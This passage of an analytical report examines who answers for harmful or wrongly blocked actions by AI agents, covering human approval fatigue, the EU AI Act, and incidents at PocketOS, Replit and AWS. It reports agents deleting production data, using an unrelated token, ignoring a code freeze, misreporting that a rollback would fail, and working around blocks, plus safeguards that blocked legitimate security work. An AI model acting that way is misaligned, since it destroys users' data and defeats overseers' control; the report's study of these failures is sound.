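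Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people who do not work in software. Each supervised a scripted day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of these excessive actions. Another group first set standing rules for four kinds of action. They mostly chose "ask", and then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Both groups reported a high degree of control. The two rates are only loosely comparable, because Yan recruited part of the second group separately and its members saw only the actions that their own rules referred to them.

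Yan's first group stopped about 60% of the excessive actions, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. They had only 18 prompts, each of which gave the recipient or amount in plain language. Some of the excessive actions were also mild, and participants may have approved them because they wanted them, which a finance manager isn't free to do with a forged invoice. For example, 88% of the first group approved a phone call to the airport.

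Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Refusing a payment usually takes more effort than approving it, because the approver has to give a reason, ring the supplier and deal with the clerk who wanted the invoice paid.

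Evidence about time pressure is less consistent. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were in a hurry. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes earlier findings as mixed and perhaps dependent on the task. Reviewers may need more time to review well, but more time alone may not be enough.

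### The moral crumple zone

An approver who misses a forged invoice is easy to blame, because their name is on the approval. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the person nearest the failure absorbs the blame, even if they had little control over it, and this protects the system and those who shaped it.

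Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the emergency cooling pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and no indicator showed that workers had left certain valves in the wrong position. For weeks, the plant's managers had also put up with trouble in the pipe that set off the accident. Elish does not clear the operators, whose actions made the accident worse, but objects to an inquiry that stops with them and leaves out the designers, managers and regulators.

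*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the idea to a person who reviews 300 of an agent's proposals a day. It treats that person's approvals as evidence that oversight has failed, and concludes that a firm relying on them "has designed for blame rather than for control". It argues that review is a safeguard the firm must operate, and that the firm's accountability does not pass to the reviewer. No court has yet divided responsibility between a firm that uses an agent and the person who reviews the agent's actions, so this remains an argument about how the law should be interpreted.

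The opposing view is that someone who accepts the job of approving also accepts its duties. The Gusto engineer who checks sensitive calls by hand told Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." Other people rely on a signature. The clerk may look less closely at an invoice because the finance manager will see it next, and if fatigue excused every missed forgery, the manager would have less reason to read anything. The example of the driver with epilepsy in the Cambridge chapter on moral responsibility also supports this view. A manager who keeps signing despite knowing that their attention fades after 50 invoices is taking a known risk with other people's money.

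### Two hundred invoices a day

Suppose the manufacturer lowers its limit after the forged invoice in case A, and the finance manager now has to clear 200 invoices a day. In an eight-hour day with no breaks or other work, that leaves 2.4 minutes for each. Calling every supplier to confirm its bank details, at ten minutes a call, would take more than 33 hours.

Suppose also that one forged invoice arrives each month. With 20 working days in a month, that is one invoice in 4,000. A manager who signed everything unread would be right 99.975% of the time, so the finance director could not judge the quality of the checking from the approval rate. If the manager caught forgeries about 5% of the time, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands late in a session, the manager would stop one forgery every 20 months on average. If the manager caught 60%, as Yan's first group did, about five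 a year would still get through. Neither rate comes from invoices, but they show how much depends on the conditions of the review.

In one version of this job, the screen shows the supplier's name, the amount and a green tick for "bank details match". The tick comes from the faulty name comparison in case A. The manager could have discovered the forgery only by making inquiries that take longer than the 2.4 minutes available. Elish's description fits this version well, and most of the responsibility belongs to whoever set the workload and whoever designed the check and the screen.

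In another version, the manager has ten invoices that day. The screen shows the old and new account numbers side by side, with a warning that they differ, and the manager can refuse any payment. Approving the forgery would then be careless, and the manager would not be a crumple zone.

A harder case is a manager who has cleared 200 invoices a day for a year, knows that nobody could properly check that many, and has told no one. Accepting the role brought a duty to report that the checking could not be done, so the manager owes the finance director an explanation for staying silent, even if the individual forgery was impossible to spot. The duty is weaker if the last person who complained lost their job over it.

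### When an approval can fairly carry responsibility

Whether an approver can fairly answer for a decision therefore depends on information, time, competence, authority to refuse and freedom from punishment for refusing. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), researchers from several disciplines, similarly argue in their framework *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to see that something is wrong and have the control to change it. They also ask firms to assign the role explicitly, train people for it and set aside time and resources. Otherwise, they warn, a firm may make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

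People asked to approve an agent's action often lack the information to judge it. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the action would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

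A clearer description of the action may still not be enough, because the information needed to judge it may lie elsewhere, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues. A payment to a supplier's registered account looks normal unless the approver knows that the agent changed that account the day before. The paper also points to research on "approval laundering", in which the action that runs differs from the one the person approved. An approver can fairly be held responsible only for what the screen showed.

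A competent approver needs more than seniority. Results from Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that an approver needs skill in the work under review, and that familiarity with AI agents is no substitute. For invoices, that means knowing the suppliers and the common frauds.

A person who signs off has to have real authority to refuse. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an AI system limited the people overseeing it to six, four, two or one possible interventions. With one option left, the person is carrying out the system's choice. The paper recommends designing oversight so that people have the knowledge and the influence over events that moral responsibility requires.

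None of these studies measured what happens when a firm penalises refusals, but a finance manager whose bonus depends on paying suppliers on time has an incentive to approve payments, because each refusal puts the bonus at risk. In case B, where a genuine payment was held over a weekend, a manager who had held the invoice for good reasons might still be blamed.

The most direct way to meet these conditions is to send people fewer decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites Anthropic's figure that running commands in a sandbox, a closed-off area where they can do little damage, cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Some products ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. The manufacturer could also slip a few known forgeries into the queue, much as Anthropic's researchers did with dangerous commands. A firm can measure an approver's catch rate only on cases where it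 already knows the answer.

Handing the rest to a classifier can leave users with little control. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, found that the only alternative to constant prompts is often a model that reviews actions under rules the user can barely influence.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law partly covers these conditions. Under the current text of the AI Act's rule on human oversight, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them (European Commission, *Article 14*). Deployers must choose suitable people to do it (European Commission, *Article 26*).

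| Condition | What the invoice approver needs | What the AI Act requires for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Old and new bank details, and what the automatic check compared | Article 14: people can understand the system's capacities and limits and interpret its output |
| Time | Few enough invoices to check each one | Not named; Article 26 requires "necessary support" |
| Competence | Knowledge of the suppliers and common frauds | Article 14: people can stay aware of automation bias; Article 26: competence and training |
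| Authority to refuse | Power to stop a payment | Article 14: people can disregard, override or halt the system; Article 26: authority |
| No penalty for refusing | A reasonable refusal does not count against the approver | Not named |

"Necessary support" could include enough time, but neither article limits how many decisions one person may review. A firm could therefore train its approvers, give them a stop button and still send them 200 cases a day. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says firms tend to point to an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. Such a chart identifies the approver but doesn't show their workload.

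The two articles do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is high-risk because of its role in products under EU safety law. Most systems in use before the relevant date will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

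Even then, the manufacturer's payment agent would probably fall outside them. Euronews (2025) gives analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications as examples of high-risk uses, and paying suppliers does not closely resemble any of these. The classification depends on what a firm uses the system for, so the manufacturer would have to check again if it used an agent to rank applicants for a job in accounts payable.

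## When a permitted action causes harm

A harmful action can get past a governance layer because someone approved it carelessly, a rule was flawed, the rule relied on wrong facts, a classifier made an error, or the agent had too much access. Sometimes no layer checked the action at all. Different people control these parts of the system, so an investigator has to find out what failed before deciding who should answer for the loss.

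An action can cause harm even when permitting it was the right decision. If the manufacturer's agent pays a deposit to a genuine supplier that unexpectedly goes bankrupt the next morning, nobody made a mistake by allowing the payment. The rest of this section covers actions that somebody should have stopped.

### Seven ways through

The table uses the manufacturer's payment agent as its example. A credential is a password, key or token that proves to another system that the caller may act.

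| How the action gets through | Example | Who could have prevented it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layer on the path | The agent pays through the bank's website, but the layer covers only the bank's payment service | Whoever connected the agent to its systems | The bank has a record of the payment and the decision log has none |
| No rule for the case | The policy covers payments but not refunds, and the default is to allow | The policy author, or whoever chose the default | The log shows that no rule matched |
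| Wrong rule | Someone enters a limit of €500,000 instead of €50,000 | The policy author and anyone who reviewed the rule | The rule in force differs from the written policy |
| Right rule, wrong facts | A check reports that bank details match when they don't | Whoever wrote or connected the check | The value in the log differs from the supplier's file |
| Classifier error | A classifier treats "pay this week's invoices" as consent to pay next month's | The vendor that instructed it, or the deployer that relied on it | The classifier had enough information to refuse |
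| Mistaken approval | The finance manager approves a payment despite a clear warning on the screen | The approver, or whoever set the workload | What the screen showed and how long the approver had |
| Credentials wider than the task | The agent's bank login can also change suppliers' details | Whoever issued the credential, or the provider that offered nothing narrower | A comparison of what the credential allows with what the task needs |

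An investigator can tell whether the rule or the facts were wrong by running the rule again with the true facts. If it now stops the payment, the rule was right and the fault lies in whatever supplied the facts. A rerun is less useful for a classifier because its outputs vary, so the investigator should check what information it had.

Several of these failures can occur in one incident. Wide credentials tend to make another failure worse because a credential's scope determines how much damage a call can do, though it doesn't explain why a layer let the call through. Where no layer covers the path, that scope may be the only control left.

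Having the power to prevent a harm is also different from being at fault for it. A person is at fault only if they had reason to see the danger and could have done something about it without an unreasonable burden.

### PocketOS: a token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* recounts that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one customers depend on. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was hosted by Railway, a cloud provider.

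PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage. To do that it needed an API token, a key that lets software send commands to another service, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single command, which deleted the volume within nine seconds.

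The backups Crane could see disappeared with it, so PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane blames both vendors. He points out that Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive commands, and that PocketOS had added its own safety rules to the project. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane faults Railway for not warning the company that the token could also delete a volume. He also objects that Railway's API deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, and that Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself. Crane left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for a later article.

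Railway accepts part of this in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The request carried a valid token, so the API treated it like a request from any other script. The token gave access to the whole account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process didn't make it obvious which kind to pick. The agent had also used an old API endpoint that deleted volumes immediately, whereas anyone deleting a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it.

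Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, emphasized the customer's role more. In a statement to ABC News, he described a "rogue customer AI" holding a token with full permissions (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway kept separate disaster backups, and Cooper and Crane both say it restored the data within 30 minutes of their getting in touch. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that users now also had 48 hours to undo deletions made through the API.

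The two companies still disagree about the token. Crane writes that customers could not limit tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab contradicts Crane on environment and resource, listing tokens that cover one workspace, one project or one environment. But the only listed option that limits which operations a token can perform is a scheme for third-party apps. If the domains belonged to the live service, a narrower token might still have been able to delete the live database.

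Cursor's side is harder to establish because ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment and printed no reply from either. Cursor's general position, described in *Agent Security*, is that terminal commands need the user's approval by default, and that users can turn on automatic approval if they accept the risk. Cursor already had that default in October 2025, six months before the deletion.

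Crane does not say which setting PocketOS used, and responsibility depends on it. If the default approval requirement was on and working, someone at PocketOS mistakenly approved the command. If PocketOS had turned on automatic approval, it had chosen to let commands run without that check. A fault in Cursor is also possible, since Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in a mode that is supposed to stop agents from acting until the user approves. Records of the run mode in force that afternoon and of any approval are needed to determine which of these happened.

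The agent's written "confession" is much weaker evidence, although it made the story famous. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it produced a list of rules it had broken. Live Science cautions that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, without truly understanding what they did. The main rule in the confession, as the agent quoted it, forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, so it did not cover deleting a cloud volume. Even a rule that did cover the deletion would have been only a written instruction to the model, and Crane himself argues that the API and the token system have to enforce such limits.

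### Replit: a freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes software from plain-English requests. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything. According to SaaStr, the agent kept making changes despite eleven warnings in capital letters. When some database queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands on live business data.

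The agent could do this because Replit then used the same database for preview, testing and production, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Permission to work on the app therefore included permission to wipe the live data. SaaStr asks whether this was its own fault and answers that it had never imagined the databases would be the same.

Replit did not blame the customer. In a post quoted by NDTV, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, and said that Replit had begun automatically separating development and production databases. Replit now says the two run on different infrastructure.

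Lemkin got the data back, though heise online reports that he lost around 100 hours of work. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent had told him a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. If he had believed it, he might have lost the data permanently. An agent's account of an incident can therefore cause further harm, besides being poor evidence.

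Lemkin gave the freeze as an instruction in a conversation, and no technical control enforced it. The same was true of most of the "do not" rules in the files that Yan studied. In the table's terms, no rule covered the case, and the agent's credentials gave it more access than its task needed. Replit ran the agent, the platform and the database, so it could have fixed both problems. Lemkin could have kept live data off a service he was still trying out, but he had no obvious reason to suspect that a test would touch that data.

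### Kiro: a misconfigured role

Kiro is a coding agent made by Amazon, whose engineers also use it. In 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption at AWS the previous December. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the main points came from four unnamed people familiar with the matter. One of them said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the Financial Times also reported that Kiro had decided to "delete and re-create the environment" it was working on.

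Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It confirmed an interruption in December but said it affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. Amazon argued that the misconfigured role, meaning a set of permissions, could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. It also called the report of a second incident "entirely false".

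Both sides agree that there was an interruption and that somebody had more access than they should have. CRN reports that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, which concedes that they were involved. The claims about the length of the interruption, the decision to delete the environment and the second incident come from the unnamed sources. Amazon wrote an internal report on the cause but has not published it, so outsiders can't check either version.

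The two explanations are compatible, because a badly configured role can make a deletion possible and an agent can then choose to delete. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but that doesn't establish that a person would have. The unnamed sources found it remarkable that the agent chose to delete a whole environment to fix a problem. Correcting the role would have been enough if the role were the only problem, but Amazon's remedy also includes peer review, which lets a second person question what the first one, or an agent, is about to do.

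Amazon built the agent, deployed it and ran the service that failed, so it answers to outsiders for the interruption under either explanation. The choice of explanation matters more for the engineers and for the reputation of Kiro, which Amazon sells to other firms. Calling the failure "user error" blames the people closest to it, as in Elish's moral crumple zone, unless Amazon also asks who designed the role and who let an agent use it unsupervised.

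### The model, the permission or the missing step

Three things went wrong in each incident, though for Kiro the first column depends on the unnamed sources.

| Incident | What the agent did | What its access allowed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Deleted a volume that nobody had asked it to delete | A token for the whole account | A delay or a confirmation on the old route into the API |
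| Replit | Ran destructive commands during a freeze | Commands on the live database | Any control that enforced the freeze |
| Kiro | Reportedly chose to delete and re-create an environment | A role with the wrong permissions | Mandatory peer review |

Changing any one of the three would probably have prevented the harm or made it easy to undo, so the parties can each name a different cause without getting the facts wrong. Crane stresses the missing confirmation, Cooper the rogue agent and its token, and Amazon the permission. It is more useful to ask which of the three someone could have reliably fixed in advance.

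A better model is the least reliable fix. Crane expected vendors to say he should have used one, but the agent was already running Anthropic's flagship model when it deleted the volume. Models have improved since, but *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in September that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Better models make such mistakes rarer, but a firm whose survival depends on one database still needs protection against them.

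An agent can type "DELETE" into a confirmation box as easily as a person can, so Crane asks for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message to the owner. That would bring in a human approver, with all the weaknesses of human approval. Railway's 48-hour delay is more reliable because somebody only has to notice within two days that the database is missing, rather than spot the danger beforehand. A firm whose customers can't find their reservations will notice within hours. A delay can't help when the harm is immediate and final, as with a payment to a thief who empties the account the same day.

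Narrow permissions work whatever the agent does and however tired the approver is, and they also cover routes that a governance layer misses. Railway has built a new, separate connection for agents with a fixed set of tools, which Abdelwahab claims makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". But a control on that connection would never have received the PocketOS agent's call, because the agent went straight to the API with a token from a file. A hook on terminal commands or a proxy on the network could have caught the call.

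### The argument from granted permission

One might argue that whoever granted an agent's permissions answers for whatever the agent does with them. An agent can do only what its credentials allow, and whoever chose those credentials could have chosen narrower ones. A service that receives an order with a valid key usually can't tell whether the key's owner intended the order. On this view, the person who granted the access was the last one who could have kept the agent within its task.

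Each vendor relies on some version of this argument. Railway's API accepted a valid token, Amazon blames a misconfigured role, and Cursor lets users turn off approval if they "accept the risk". Many people online applied the same reasoning to PocketOS. The title of Baba Aissa (2026), *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"), comes from one such verdict. The argument is attractive because it nearly always leads to a person, which closes most of the responsibility gap that worried Matthias, and because it gives firms a reason to grant less access.

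A deployer can reply that it cannot foresee every use of a permission. Crane never gave the token to the agent. PocketOS created it for work on web domains and left it in a file, where the agent found it. This reply is only partly convincing, because a firm needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events, as with the driver who knows about their epilepsy. An agent that can read files and run commands on a computer can use any key stored there in readable form. A competent engineer should have seen that danger in April 2026, nine months after the Replit deletion. But if Railway's process for creating the token gave no warning, the engineer could not easily have seen that a token for domains could delete a database.

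The deployer can also make a stronger objection, that it cannot inspect all of a vendor's defaults. Cursor's settings show how much a deployer would have to track. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the company stopped offering new users the option to approve every command themselves on 22 May 2026, although leaving the list of approved commands empty has the same effect. A week later it made a classifier the recommended default, so a firm that checked its settings carefully in April would have had to check them again in June. By default, the agent can read files outside the project without asking, and the setting to make it ask has existed only since October. Agents that run on Cursor's cloud machines never ask for approval.

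Users sometimes grant permission with barely any thought. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *'Composer 2 Fast' prompting to approve most, if not all*, a user describes a pop-up that offers to approve everything automatically from then on, and says it is easy to mistake for an announcement and click. That is one user's impression, and nothing connects it to PocketOS. But if a firm loses its data after an employee clicks on such a pop-up, the vendor that designed it can hardly claim that the customer knowingly accepted the risk.

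The reply also has limits. Cursor publishes these defaults, lets a company's administrators set the modes for a whole team, and warns that its list of approved commands is "best-effort, not a security boundary". A large firm with a security department has little excuse for not reading this. A business the size of PocketOS has a better excuse, but it also chose to keep its customers' data where an agent could access it.

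It is fairest for whoever grants a permission to answer for what they could have learned by reading the documentation or running a simple test, and for the vendor to answer for what it hid, described badly or gave customers no way to narrow. PocketOS then answers for leaving a powerful token on a developer's machine and for having no recent backup elsewhere, since Railway's documentation, which Crane himself quotes, warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Railway answers for the unclear choice of tokens and for the missing delay. It added the delay within a week, which shows that it could have prevented the loss. A quick repair doesn't prove negligence, but Railway already had the same safeguard on its website, so it knew that people delete volumes by mistake.

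Under this division, Lemkin, the customer in the Replit case, has little to answer for because he had no separate database to choose. Amazon answers for everything in the Kiro case because it both set the permission and wrote the defaults. How much of this a court would accept, and who would pay, depends on law and contract.

### Case A

In case A, the manufacturer's agent paid a forged invoice for €48,000 because a check compared only the supplier's name. The call went through the governance layer, which had a rule about changed bank details. That rule would have stopped the payment if the check had reported that the account number was new. The rule was therefore correct but received incorrect information. The decision log should contain the value `true` for `payee_matches_file`, even though the account number paid differs from the one in the supplier's file. Anyone could reproduce the fault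 by running the check with the correct name and a made-up account number.

The €50,000 limit is defensible even though the forgery came in just below it. A fraudster who knows the limit can stay under any figure the manufacturer picks, and a much lower one would send the finance manager too many invoices to review. Restricting the agent's credentials would be a better fix. If the bank offers to limit payments to accounts registered in advance, the manufacturer could have had it refuse the forged account even after the layer permitted the payment. In that case, whoever arranged the agent's access to the bank shares responsibility with whoever wrote the layer's check.

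The argument from granted permission applies only in part. The manufacturer allowed its agent to pay approved suppliers, and the thief was not one of them. But it gave the agent the means to pay any account, and it knew forged bank details were a risk because it had a rule against them. If its own staff wrote the name comparison, responsibility stays with the manufacturer. If the governance-software vendor supplied it under the label "bank details match", the vendor answers for a misleading description. The manufacturer still has to explain why nobody tested the check before the agent started paying invoices, since one test invoice with the wrong account number would have exposed the fault.

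## When a legitimate action is blocked

In case B, the manufacturer lost €90,000 because nobody looked at a held €12,000 payment in time. The cost of a wrong block therefore depends heavily on what the agent and the people around it do next.

### What the agent does next

After a block, an agent can try another way, ask a person, stop, or carry on as if the action had worked.

When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, it relies mainly on the agent trying another way, and Anthropic instructs the agent not to work around the limit. A wrong block usually means a single retry. This suits programming, where there are often several ways to get the same result, but a payment to a bearings maker has no substitute. If the agent split the €12,000 into smaller sums to get under a limit, it would be doing what the layer exists to prevent.

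Agents sometimes work around obstacles. Anthropic gives two examples adapted from its internal incident log. In one, a command to release software failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with a setting that skipped the check. In the other, an agent hit a login error and started searching files for other keys. The PocketOS agent also looked for a key after a credential failed to match. A governance layer that wrongly blocks one action can therefore end up wrongly permitting another if it doesn't cover the agent's second route.

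Wrong blocks also count towards auto mode's limits of three in a row or twenty in a session, after which a person takes over. At Anthropic's measured rate of 0.4%, an agent would make about 5,000 legitimate calls before reaching twenty. Wrong blocks aren't independent, so three in a row is more likely than the one-in-16-million chance that rate would otherwise imply. An agent that has to send code to a server the classifier doesn't recognise may be blocked for the same reason every time, and so reach the limit almost at once.

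Ending the program when no user is present, as Claude Code does, prevents further damage but can leave a job half done. A payment agent might stop after paying 60 of the week's 100 invoices, and somebody would have to work out which ones it had paid.

A block is worse for the person waiting when the agent mistakes it for a success, because nobody starts looking for the problem. Ordinary software design can cause this mistake. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes how the service responds when a safeguard blocks a request from a customer's own program to a Fable model. Unless the customer has set up a fallback, the service returns code 200, the standard web code for success, and reports the block as a "stop reason" inside the response. A program that checks only the code will continue as though it had an answer. Similarly, a payment agent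 might read "request received" as "paid", and the clerk would then assure the supplier that the money was on its way.

### Refusals, delays and silence

A clerk who knows the layer has refused a payment can correct the invoice, ask for an override or pay by hand. A delay is harder to act on because nobody has made a decision for the clerk to challenge. In case B the payment would probably have appeared as "pending", as a normal payment would on a Friday afternoon.

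Vendors' safeguards can delay requests as well as refuse them. OpenAI's safety systems can block a request, slow it or send it to another model, and OpenAI distinguishes the messages these systems produce from refusals, in which the model itself answers but declines to help. A deployer that counts only refusals will miss the requests that the safety systems slowed or rerouted.

Users can't act on a refusal they can't see. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it had set the model to give deliberately weaker help with building advanced AI models. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page safety document, and that users would see no sign of it in their conversations. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the methods, which included changing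 the user's prompt and using "steering vectors" to adjust the model's internal activity as it works.

Anyone who knows about a safeguard can look for a way around it, which is a reason to keep it secret. Anthropic argued that its safeguards would avoid speeding up the people most willing to break its terms, which forbid using Claude to develop competing models. It estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic. But users couldn't tell whether their own requests were affected, so any researcher who got a poor answer had reason to suspect Anthropic. After critics called the policy "secret sabotage", Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and agreed to make the safeguards visible.

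### Blocks that the deployer cannot lift

If the manufacturer's own rule stops a payment, the manufacturer can change the rule. If the block comes from a safeguard that a vendor built into the model, the manufacturer can only reword the request, apply for an exemption or use a different model.

Most of Fable 5's safeguards were visible from the start. Anthropic built classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said it made the classifiers broad because defenders and attackers can ask the same question, and attackers have a strong motive to keep trying until something gets through. It also said it wanted to release the model quickly and accepted that cautious settings would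 sometimes flag harmless requests.

The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but some users encountered them far more often. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to the older model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* shows a 100% fallback rate on one test, ProgramBench, and reports that professional testers couldn't readily tell which model they were getting.

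Newer Fable models have similar safeguards. These check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A supplier's invoice for laboratory chemicals could in principle trigger a safeguard, even if the clerk had typed only "pay this week's invoices".

A block of this kind hindered the investigation of an attack in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent broke into some of the systems of the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. To work out what the agent had done, the security team wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. That meant submitting real attack commands, and the model vendors' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team switched to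 GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines.

Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the networking company Cisco, writes that the switch delayed the response. Hugging Face doesn't say how long any delay lasted, and says that AI analysis let it do in hours what usually takes days. The refusals clearly hindered the response, but the extent is unknown. Talos also points out that Hugging Face was unusually well placed to switch because hosting such models is its business. A firm without that expertise might have had to read the records by hand.

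Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident, but says its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further, calling vendors' models dangerous to rely on during an attack (Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*), though his company benefits when firms choose open models. Talos instead wants each organisation to control the safeguards on the models it uses. That goes too far for a shared commercial model, because an attacker could open an account and switch off the filter like any other customer.

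### Asking the vendor for an exemption

Vendors have tried to avoid blocking legitimate actions by checking who the customer is. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three levels of access, and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, has two.

| Programme and level | Intended for | Who can apply | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malicious software | Organisations and individuals | Target of two days |
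| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised attempts to break into systems | Organisations | Target of two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | No target; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Defensive work | Organisations and individuals | No published target |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorised attacks and vulnerability research | Organisations | No published target |

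Even two days is too long for a company under attack, so a firm has to apply before it needs the exemption. Both vendors warn that approval doesn't remove every block. Anthropic requires applicants to prove their identity and, in most cases, to let it keep their data. It can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

The programmes are less suited to people who only occasionally do security work. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code for easy security improvements. It found a problem that could be fixed with one line of code, and then a safeguard stopped the work. The engineer refused to submit a passport or wait days for an answer, and finished the job with an open model. This is one angry account, but Anthropic says developers don't need an exemption for everyday secure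 development, so the block was probably wrong by its own standard.

Applicants rejected by Anthropic can reapply after seven days. OpenAI sometimes offers another attempt at verification, but its support staff can't override the result or give details of the checks. In a post on OpenAI's forum titled *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user reported passing the identity check but failing the application. The user also reported being told by support that it couldn't escalate the case, which in Bovens's terms left the user with nobody to demand an account from.

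The vendor should answer for how broad its safeguards are and how clearly it reports a block. The deployer should answer for having no alternative when a known safeguard blocks legitimate work. Hugging Face wrote that it had not anticipated the problem, but now that it has disclosed it, other security teams can't easily say the same.

### What the law requires after a refusal

When a governance layer turns somebody down, that person usually has no legal right to know why. The table lists four important exceptions.

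| Rule | When it applies | What the person can expect | Does it help the supplier in case B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSD2, Article 79 (EU) | A bank or other payment provider refuses a payment order | Notice, reasons if possible, and a way to correct factual mistakes | No, because the manufacturer's own layer stopped the payment |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | A lender turns down a credit application or withdraws credit | The main specific reasons, or the right to ask for them | No, because nobody applied for credit |
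| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | A fully automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on an individual | Human review and a chance to contest the decision | No, if the supplier is a company |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | A firm relies on certain high-risk AI for a decision that significantly affects a person | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably not, because paying suppliers doesn't resemble the listed uses |

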